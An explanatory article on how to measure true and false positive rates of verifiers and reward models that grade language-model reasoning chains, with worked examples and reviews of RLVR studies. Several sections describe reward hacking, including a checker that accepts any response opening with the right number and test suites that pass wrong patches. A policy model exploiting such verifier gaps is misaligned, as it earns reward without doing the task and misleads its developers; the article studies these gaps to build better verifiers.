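# True and False Positive Rates of Reward Models That Grade Reasoning Chains

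## What do the four rates measure when a verifier grades reasoning chains?

A reasoning chain consists of the steps a language model writes to reach an answer, along with the answer itself. Developers train models to reason by having them write many chains, grading each chain automatically, and making the models more likely to write chains like those that received good grades. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the system that accepts or rejects its chains the verifier. A verifier can err by rejecting good reasoning or accepting bad reasoning. The four rates measure how often it makes each of these errors, how often it correctly accepts good reasoning, and how often it correctly rejects bad reasoning.

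Counting a verifier's errors requires a definition of good reasoning. A chain is sound if its final answer is right and every step the answer needs is valid. Any other chain is flawed, even if it reaches the right answer through an invalid step. Many studies label chains by the final answer alone because that is easier, so their rates measure something slightly different, which is how well the verifier separates chains with right answers from chains with wrong ones.

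### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker ignores the steps, extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals a reference answer, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. A string-matching checker can reject "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". A test suite does the equivalent job for code by running the program on chosen inputs, and training then "treats a pass as ground truth", in the words of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

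Other verifiers are trained models. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole chain, usually a prediction of whether the solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step. A language-model judge receives the problem, the chain, an instruction to grade the chain and sometimes a reference answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that write out their own reasoning about the chain before giving a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect".

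Unlike a judge, which returns a verdict, a reward model returns a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting a chain. A chain that scores 0.7 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8. If the model scores each step, someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems with human labels on every step, marks each step right or wrong at a fixed threshold and counts a solution as wrong if any step is marked wrong. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, instead tunes the threshold for each subject on 40 chains set aside for this purpose, half with correct reasoning and half with flawed, and keeps the one that best balances accuracy on the two halves. A reward model's published error rate therefore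 depends on the threshold as well as the model, and raising the threshold makes the same model reject more chains, both correct and flawed.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on the verifier's decisions. For each problem the policy writes a group of chains, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then computes an advantage for each chain:

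advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts three chains out of eight, the mean reward is 0.375, each accepted chain gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each rejected chain gets about −0.77. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

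This calculation uses the verifier's grade for a chain, not the chain's true quality. That makes reward hacking possible, in which the policy's reward rises while its true performance stalls or falls. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, builds deliberately defective verifiers to show that ordinary bugs can cause this. One of them, a mathematics checker, takes the first number in a response as the answer, so a response can open with the right number, end on a wrong one and still receive the reward. The policy can learn this from repeated reward, without access to the checker's code.

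### A thousand chains

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 chains, 600 of them sound and 400 flawed. The verifier accepts 540 of the sound chains and 80 of the flawed ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Flawed | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. With acceptance as the "positive" outcome, its four inner cells give four rates:

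- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound chains that the verifier accepts: 540/600 = 0.90.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of sound chains that it rejects: 60/600 = 0.10.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of flawed chains that it accepts: 80/400 = 0.20.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed chains that it rejects: 320/400 = 0.80.

Each rate's denominator is the number of chains in one row of the table, not the total of 1,000. TPR and FNR are shares of the 600 sound chains, so they add up to 1. FPR and TNR are shares of the 400 flawed chains, so they also add up to 1. One rate from each row is therefore enough to calculate the other two.

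Papers on noisy rewards often write the two error rates, FPR and FNR, as conditional probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use ρ₀ for the probability of a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, and ρ₁ for the probability of a reward of 0 when the true reward is 1. In the example, ρ₀ is 0.20 and ρ₁ is 0.10. They also require ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1, which is equivalent to requiring that TPR exceed FPR. A verifier that accepted 70% of chains at random would have an FPR of 0.70 and an FNR of 0.30, which sum to 1.

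The rows are independent, so a verifier can have a good rate in one and a terrible rate in the other. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 model-written solutions with right answers and made an edited copy of each, changing one number in the middle of the reasoning to a close but wrong value and leaving the answer alone. Three language-model judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited copies. If we treat the originals as sound (they were selected by their answers, so some may contain bad steps of their own), the judges had an excellent TPR but an almost identical FPR on this kind of flaw, which made them useless for telling the two sets apart.

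A low FPR can be just as uninformative. Ray ran jsonschema, an open-source validator for structured data, on 80 incorrect tool calls. It accepted none of them, for an FPR of zero, but it had also failed to parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so the FNR had no denominator, and Ray reports it as not applicable rather than zero.

Error rates differ widely between verifiers. In the results Gupta and Joshi collect, correctness usually means a correct final answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. On other test data, a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had an FPR of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The incorrect responses in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier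 to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

During training, each outcome in the table affects the policy differently. When the verifier accepts a sound chain, the policy moves towards reasoning that works, and when it rejects a flawed chain, the policy moves away from a mistake. A verifier that makes no errors produces only these two outcomes. If exactly three chains in the earlier group of eight are sound, such a verifier gives each sound chain the advantage of +1.29 shown above and each flawed chain −0.77.

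If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the three sound chains, the group mean drops to 0.25 and the rejected chain gets an advantage of −0.58, so training makes that valid reasoning less likely. If it instead accepts all three sound chains and one flawed chain, the mean rises to 0.5. The flawed chain's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00, and each sound chain's advantage falls from +1.29 to +1.00. Ray ties reward hacking more closely to false positives than to false negatives because false positives are cases where the policy can earn reward without solving the task.

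### "Positive" can mean the opposite

So far "positive" has meant "accepted". Work on error detection often uses the word the other way round. There the verifier's job is to find mistakes, and a positive is a mistake found, much as a positive medical test is a disease found. A false positive is then a false alarm on good reasoning, which is a false negative under the acceptance convention. The verifier from the example has not changed at all in this table:

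| What happened | Chains | Acceptance is positive | Error found is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain accepted | 540 | True positive | True negative |
| Sound chain rejected | 60 | False negative | False positive |
| Flawed chain rejected | 320 | True negative | True positive |
| Flawed chain accepted | 80 | False positive | False negative |

Under the acceptance convention, the verifier's FPR is 0.20. Under the error-detection convention, its FPR is 0.10 (60/600) and its TPR, or recall, is 0.80 (320/400). Someone comparing it with another verifier whose FPR was calculated under the other convention could easily pick the wrong one.

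Both conventions have been used on one benchmark, *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues define TPR as accuracy on correct samples. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use the same 200 solutions with "contains error" as the positive class. Their method runs a verifier several times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. More runs therefore reject more good proofs and let fewer bad ones through, which they correctly describe, under their convention, as more false positives and fewer false negatives. A reader who took acceptance as positive would wrongly conclude that extra checking lets more bad proofs through.

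*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also counts flags on valid steps as false positives. On two samples, its detector caught every error but had a precision below 0.1, so more than nine in ten flags were on valid steps. That would be a serious nuisance for a person checking the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that a verifier rewards flawed chains. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) avoids confusion about what "positive" means by using the terms "true acceptance" and "true rejection", but few papers have adopted them. From here on, "positive" always means an acceptance.

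### A share of what?

Some papers use the same definition of a false positive but divide the count by a total other than the number of flawed chains. In the example, the 80 accepted flawed chains are 20% of the flawed chains, 12.9% of the 620 accepted chains and 8% of all chains. The 60 rejected sound chains are 10% of the sound chains, 15.8% of the 380 rejected chains and 6% of all chains. All of these percentages can be useful, but only the share of flawed chains accepted (20%) is the FPR, and only the share of sound chains rejected (10%) is the FNR.

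*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines its "false positive rate" as a share of the responses that an automatic answer check marked correct. In the example, this definition gives 12.9%. That number depends on how many sound chains the policy wrote, whereas the FPR defined above does not.

Cai and colleagues cite a widely repeated audit finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker had marked incorrect were correct. This is a share of rejected responses, whereas the FNR is a share of correct responses and could be far smaller. If a checker accepted 900 responses, all correct, and rejected 100, of which 38 were correct, its FNR would be 38/938, or about 4%.

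Ray reports rates with both kinds of denominator for the same cases. The defective mathematics checker had an FPR of 83%, calculated over 120 incorrect responses per run. It also had an "exploit-candidate rate" of 50%, which is the share of all 200 cases that it accepted and a stricter checker rejected. Each percentage represents about 100 responses.

In their step-level benchmark, Sun and colleagues compute both error rates over flawed chains only. Their "false positive" is a chain in which the model flagged a step before the first real error, and their "false negative" is one in which it missed that first error. GPT-5.5 had a false positive rate of 41.7% and a false negative rate of 18.1% by these definitions, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had rates of 16.6% and 56.7%. A verifier that flags the wrong step of a flawed chain still rejects the chain, so if its verdict is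 used as a reward, GPT-5.5's 41.7% are all correct rejections. The Qwen model's FPR (the share of flawed chains it accepts) is at most 56.7% in these data, because it may have flagged a later step in some of the chains whose first error it missed. Neither measure shows how often the models reject sound chains.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* also counts a true negative only if the verifier identifies the erroneous step. This stricter requirement can change scores considerably. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's average of TPR and TNR was 89.7% when it only had to judge whether a solution was entirely correct, and 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step.

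Sometimes a verifier returns no verdict because a judge runs out of tokens or a program crashes. Zhou and colleagues score each such case as half an acceptance. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers written for AI agents, counts these cases in the denominators but not as correct verdicts. A crash on a flawed case therefore lowers the TNR even though the verifier accepted nothing, and subtracting that TNR from 1 would overstate the FPR. Reporting the counts avoids most of this trouble. Ray, for example, reports that the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 incorrect responses and rejected 0 of 40 correct ones.

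## Does a right answer reached by flawed steps count as a true positive?

Accepting a chain that reaches a right answer by flawed steps counts as a true positive if chains are labeled only by their final answers, but as a false positive if they are labeled by whether their reasoning is sound.

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 chains and 700 have the right answer, but 140 of those got there by flawed steps. That leaves 560 sound chains and 440 flawed ones. A perfect answer checker accepts exactly the 700 chains with the right answer.

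| | Answer labels | Soundness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains labelled good | 700 | 560 |
| Chains labelled bad | 300 | 440 |
| Bad chains accepted | 0 | 140 |
| TPR | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 0% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 86% |

The checker makes the same 1,000 decisions in both columns. Answer labels can also make a good verifier look bad. A verifier that judged every step perfectly would accept only the 560 sound chains, so its FNR under answer labels would be 20% (140/700).

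Researchers were interested in this distinction before the term RLVR existed. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on the reasoning process with feedback on the final answer.

### How flawed steps reach right answers

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four of its responses to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro compared each response with a reference solution, reported any errors and explained how flawed reasoning could still have led to the right answer. It then condensed its reports into a draft list of error types. Four annotators with advanced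 mathematical training checked the responses and assigned each flawed one to a type or to "Other", and the researchers used the results to revise the list.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
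| Miracle Steps | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the maximum area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One response can show several types of flaw, and some types are more serious than others. Someone marking the work might forgive a missing check that x isn't 0, but in a Miracle Step the written reasoning does not produce the answer.

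To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with Miracle Steps, the share was 83%, compared with 63% for the other types. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining, though they describe the link as correlational.

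Chains that reach a right answer by flawed steps are common. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 right-answer chains (38%) from the answer-trained model, in the sample that the researchers used to compare Gemini's verdicts with human ones. Larger models from 2025 also produced such chains. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, they made up 4 of the 29 solutions counted for GPT-5 and 12 of the 25 for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's solutions were so terse that annotators struggled to assess them.

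Models that reason about images can also reach right answers by flawed steps. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly counted four horses in a photograph, but had missed one on the far left and made up another behind a fence. In one training epoch of about 230,000 responses, they identified 20,600 (8.9%) with a right answer and flawed reasoning. They checked 1,000 such cases by hand and confirmed 95.8%. Their reward model rejected about 118,000 responses. If those rejections were correct, a checker that graded only the answers would have had an FPR of about 17%.

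A judge that reads the steps can still miss flaws in them. Lu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reward model was tested on a set of chains that reached the right answer through flawed steps. It rejected 50% of them when given only the reference answer and 82% when given a full reference solution. The comparison favours the full solution, because every chain in the set had already failed a similar check against one.

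### What a rubric reward changed

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer reward with a rubric reward. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with points for things like checking a domain condition or linking one step to the next. The researchers trained a small reward model to reproduce Gemini's marks and used its scores to train the policy.

They evaluated both policies with two measures. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled solutions has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini to judge that solution's reasoning sound. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the rubric reward raised Verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between the standard and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that the standard score rose too, from about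 58% to about 84%.

Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions, which have more places for errors.

The counts behind the 71% figure leave out every chain that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward cannot fix a flaw the rubric does not catch. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, marked the training data and graded the results. The change is smaller in the human labels, where 153 of the rubric-trained policy's 457 right-answer chains were flawed (33%), compared with 38% for the answer-trained policy. These percentages aren't perfectly comparable, since the two policies may have answered different problems correctly.

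The human labels also allow us to calculate Gemini's own rates as a judge of right-answer chains. It accepted 462 of 555 sound chains and 9 of 304 flawed ones, for a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 3%. Verified Pass@N may therefore understate how often both policies reason soundly. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations" and cite a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of *accepted* chains that were sound. The annotators judged 93 (24%) of the 388 chains Gemini flagged to be sound.

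The small reward model that trained the policy was more lenient. Among the chains to which it gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

### Why an answer-only reward can still favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers alone usually teaches a model to reason well, not badly as these results might suggest. Their reason is that valid reasoning reaches right answers more often than invalid reasoning does.

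Let α be the probability that a chain with valid reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for invalid reasoning, and p the share of chains whose reasoning is valid. The average reward in a large group is then pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages are:

- valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- invalid reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

When α is greater than β, valid reasoning has a positive expected advantage and invalid reasoning has a negative one, so training makes valid reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β because pretraining has given the model some knowledge and logic.

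In the example of 1,000 chains, suppose all 300 wrong answers come from invalid reasoning. Then α is 1 and β is 140/440, or about 0.32. α and β are the answer checker's TPR and FPR when measured against soundness labels, so the assumption requires the TPR to exceed the FPR. The expected advantage is about +0.65 for sound chains and −0.83 for flawed ones.

However, the −0.83 is an average over 300 flawed chains with wrong answers, which get −1.53 each, and 140 with right answers, which get +0.65 each, the same as the sound chains. So any kind of flawed chain that reaches the right answer more often than the group average has a positive expected advantage. If remembered answers are usually right, a habit of jumping to them could spread even while flawed chains as a whole become rarer.

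To test their claim, Wen and colleagues introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. Suppose a model writes G chains for a problem, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and valid reasoning. Then:

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

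With eight chains, three right answers and only one of those soundly reasoned, Pass@4 is 93% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. By Pass@K, the original model catches up with the trained one as K grows, then overtakes it. Other researchers had taken this as evidence that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions faster. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

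All the CoT-Pass@K results depend on another model's grading. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the ones under test, judged each chain three times, and the researchers reported results for chains that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks. They also checked many verdicts by hand and name the reliance on a model judge as a key limitation. Three verdicts from one model probably share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that even nine different frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

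Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their result could also mean the policy learned to write chains in which this judge could not find an error. Training never used the judge's verdicts, so nothing rewarded the policy for fooling it, but errors could still have been harder to find in more polished chains.

Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They fine-tuned copies of the original model on chains from different stages of training, and the copies trained on later chains generally did better on AIME, even when the judge had marked those chains as flawed.

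### When the argument fails

The argument does not hold for any problem where α is not greater than β. For example, a misconception from pretraining might happen to give the right answer, and training would then reinforce it. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained by RLVR, wrote chains that were hard to read and mixed languages.

Answer-only training also stops working once every chain in a group has the right answer, because all the advantages are then zero. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, most training questions were close to this state after 400 steps. Yet on those questions the judge accepted the reasoning in a median of only about 70% of the right-answer chains. If nearly every chain has the right answer and about three in ten are flawed, nearly every flawed chain must have the right answer. On such questions, β and the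 answer checker's FPR against soundness labels must therefore both be close to 1, although Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training. The judge may have wrongly rejected some sound chains, but β and the FPR could be much lower only if nearly all of its rejections were wrong.

The argument also applies to properties other than valid reasoning. In a preprint of the same title, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply it to length, arguing that if longer chains reach right answers more often, training favours longer chains, even on simple problems that don't need them. The theorem covers only the problems in training and doesn't guarantee anything about new ones.

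Wen's and Mang's findings conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues show that answer-only training can increase the share of sound reasoning. But both studies find that, after such training, a judge or an annotator still considers the reasoning behind roughly a third of right answers flawed. The studies used different models, problems and graders, so the two figures may be similar partly by luck.

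### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reference labels are correct. Suppose a perfect verifier grades 600 sound and 400 flawed chains, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 30 sound chains are labeled "flawed" and 20 flawed chains are labeled "sound". The verifier judges all 50 correctly, but they count as errors, so its measured FPR is 7.3% (30/410) and its measured FNR is 3.4% (20/590). With labels this noisy, the test cannot distinguish a true FPR of 1% from one of zero.

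Wrong labels can also hide a checker's errors. If the same wrong answer key supplies both the training reward and the test labels, the checker rejects right answers and accepts the key's wrong answer, yet it matches the test labels every time.

The audits that Gupta and Joshi collect suggest that label errors are often too common to ignore:

- HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had wrong reference solutions in 11% of cases.
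- About 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, a dataset for training process reward models.
- In a sample of Text2SQL data, which pairs questions with database queries, 62% had annotation errors.
- One study deliberately built a set of wrong labels from a model's mistakes, and 16.4% of them proved to be correct. The original answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

A stricter reference is not always more accurate. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended test suite rejected. This is an FPR of 15.3% if the extended suite is treated as correct, but inspection found that only about half of such programs were wrong.

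Mang and colleagues dealt with doubtful answer keys by dropping training problems where Gemini's solution disagreed with the key. This removes many wrong keys, but also problems that are too hard for Gemini.

Labeling steps is also difficult because people can agree about what a chain says and still disagree about whether it is flawed. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a point goes through the same sequence of reflections and shifts six times, and the task is to find where it started. The rubric-trained policy shows that applying the sequence twice returns any point to its original position, and gives the right answer. It then adds an unnecessary check in which it writes (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues present this chain as a false positive, but it is sound under the definition used here, which requires only that the steps supporting the answer be valid. The choice of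 definition affects their results, because the errors that rose under the rubric reward, from 67 to 118, were those that don't affect the answer.

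## How can high accuracy hide a verifier that accepts flawed chains?

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across all chains, sound and flawed. If most chains in a test are sound, a verifier can accept nearly all of them, along with most of the flawed ones, and still have high accuracy.

Let p be the base rate, which is the share of graded chains that are sound. Out of N chains, pN are sound, and the verifier correctly accepts TPR × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are flawed, and it correctly rejects TNR × (1 − p)N of them. Adding the correct verdicts and dividing by N gives:

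accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of TPR and TNR, and the weights come from the test set, not the verifier.

Suppose 90% of the chains are sound. A verifier that accepts every chain has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1, and its accuracy is 90%. A verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has the same accuracy, because it is right about 90% of the sound chains and 90% of the flawed ones. Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR, is 0 for the first verifier and 0.80 for the second. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for any verifier that accepts sound and flawed chains at the same rate.

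The same formula gives the highest FPR possible at a given accuracy. Accepted flawed chains make up (1 − p) × FPR of all chains. This share cannot exceed the verifier's total error rate, 1 − accuracy, so the FPR is at most (1 − accuracy)/(1 − p). If 90% of the chains are sound, a verifier with 95% accuracy could still accept half of the flawed ones. The same accuracy would limit the FPR to 10% if half of the chains were sound.

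Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper on choosing language-model judges. They compared two judges that look for safety violations on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. They count a detected violation as the positive, so the table below converts their counts to make acceptance the positive.

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
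|---|---|---|
| Good responses accepted | 784 of 917 (TPR 85%) | 848 of 917 (TPR 92%) |
| Violating responses accepted | 20 of 83 (FPR 24%) | 36 of 83 (FPR 43%) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The more accurate judge accepts almost twice as many violations. It scores higher because it makes 64 fewer mistakes on good responses and only 16 more on violating ones, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. If both judges kept the same error rates, the ranking would reverse on a test set where good responses made up less than about 73% of the total. These judges grade safety rather than reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies to reasoning chains.

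### What share of the accepted chains is sound?

A policy learns to write more chains like the accepted ones, so it matters how many of those are sound. This share is the verifier's precision. Of all chains, p × TPR are sound and accepted, and (1 − p) × FPR are flawed and accepted, so:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the probability that the verifier accepts a sound chain into precision, the probability that an accepted chain is sound. The other accepted chains are flawed but still earned a reward. Their share, 1 − precision, is called the hacked share.

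The verifier in the running example graded 600 sound and 400 flawed chains, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20. In the next table, those rates and the total of 1,000 chains stay fixed, and only the share of sound chains changes.

| Sound chains | Sound and accepted | Flawed and accepted | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 20 | 89.0% | 97.6% |
| 60% | 540 | 80 | 86.0% | 87.1% |
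| 30% | 270 | 140 | 83.0% | 65.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 80.5% | 19.1% |

When the share of sound chains drops from 60% to 5%, the verifier's accuracy falls by only 5.5 points, but the share of accepted chains that are flawed rises from about one in eight to four in five. At 5%, a verifier that rejected every chain would be 95% accurate, compared with 80.5% for this one, although the policy would learn nothing from it.

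By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted chain is sound are the odds before grading multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 for this verifier. At a base rate of 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75. At 5%, they rise from 1:19 to about 1:4, so an accepted chain is still probably flawed. With the same TPR, the verifier would need an FPR of about 0.5% to reach 90% precision at that base rate.

A training run usually includes both easy and hard problems, so the same verifier can be reliable on some and misleading on others. If the policy solves a problem soundly in one attempt out of twenty, the base rate of sound chains on that problem is 5%, even if the average over all problems is 60%. A single precision figure for the whole run would hide this variation. The base rate is also rarely known in advance, and estimating it from the verifier's verdicts requires knowing the verifier's error rates.

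### Which errors do real verifiers make?

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the results Gupta and Joshi collect, these checkers have, on mathematics, a precision of at least 0.99 and an average TPR between 0.86 and 0.93. On general-science questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, the TPR falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. An audit in the same survey tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found that one checker produced false positives, accepting answers that were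 off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

The precision of 0.99 was measured against answer labels. Among the chains from Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model that reached the right answer, 38% were flawed, so even a perfect answer checker would have had a precision of only 62% when measured against soundness labels.

Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, the measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. In another study, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. That figure is the share of tasks with at least one exploitable gap, not the share of wrong patches that pass, so it isn't an FPR. Test suites can also err by rejecting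 correct programs. Of the repair tests written by language models, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and a response from the model QwQ-32B. Human experts checked whether each response matched the reference and labeled 45% of the responses correct. Models trained specifically as verifiers were generally more accurate than general-purpose models but missed more correct answers. The general-purpose models accepted more varied wording but carried a higher risk of false positives.

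The nearly even split makes accuracy more informative here than in the safety example. One specialized verifier, xVerify-9B-C, had an accuracy of 89.07% when it saw only the final answers. At that accuracy, its FPR could be at most about 20%, if every error were a false positive, and its FNR at most about 24%, if every error were a false negative.

#### A misread error profile

Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a language-model verifier on MATH-500. Both figures are shares of all 500 responses, so it would be a mistake to read them as an FPR and an FNR, which would give a J of 0.50. They come from Cai and colleagues, who call them "marginal rates" in their appendix and report 168 false positives and 81 false negatives. The verifier was therefore right on only 251 responses, an accuracy of 50.2%.

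If S of the responses had the right answer, the true rates are FPR = 168/(500 − S) and FNR = 81/S. Whatever S is, the FPR must be at least 40% and the FNR at least 24%. They cannot both be that low, because a larger S lowers the FNR but raises the FPR. The largest possible J is about 0.04, when S is about 205, so the verifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on these responses.

The verifier may have done slightly worse than chance. The responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 52.0% on MATH-500 before training, according to Cai and colleagues' main results. If about 260 of the 500 answers were right, the verifier's FPR was 70%, its FNR was 31% and its J was −0.01.

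The rule checker's figure of 10.4% false negatives on the same responses is also a share of the total. The checker wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none, so its accuracy was 89.6%. If 260 of the responses had right answers, its FNR would be 20%, about twice the quoted figure.

The reward model AceMath-7B-RM has the opposite profile from that language-model verifier, with an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%. Gupta and Joshi take these estimates from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which defines each rate as the probability of a wrong reward given the true one. Those definitions match the ones used here, so J is 0.59. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking AceMath against the language-model verifier, because the wrong answers in AceMath's test were synthetic.

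### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Giving TPR and TNR equal weight removes the base rate from the accuracy formula:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2 = (J + 1)/2

A verifier that accepts every chain or rejects every chain has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any test set. Balanced accuracy and J always rank verifiers in the same order because one is the other rescaled. When half of the test chains are sound, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

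Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare models. Suppose a share x of a model's responses is truly good. The judge will accept a share y:

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

If two models' true shares of sound chains differ by Δx, their accepted shares differ by J × Δx, provided the verifier has the same error rates on both models. The verifier in the running example has a J of 0.70. It accepts 62% of chains from a model whose chains are 60% sound and 55% from a model whose chains are 50% sound, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the same factor in the learning signal when a verifier's errors are random.

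Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons. In each, they generated three judges with random error rates and five models with different shares of violations, then chose a judge by its score on 800 labeled examples. In 75.2% of comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1 (described below). They drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently from between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. The differences could be smaller among judges good enough to consider using.

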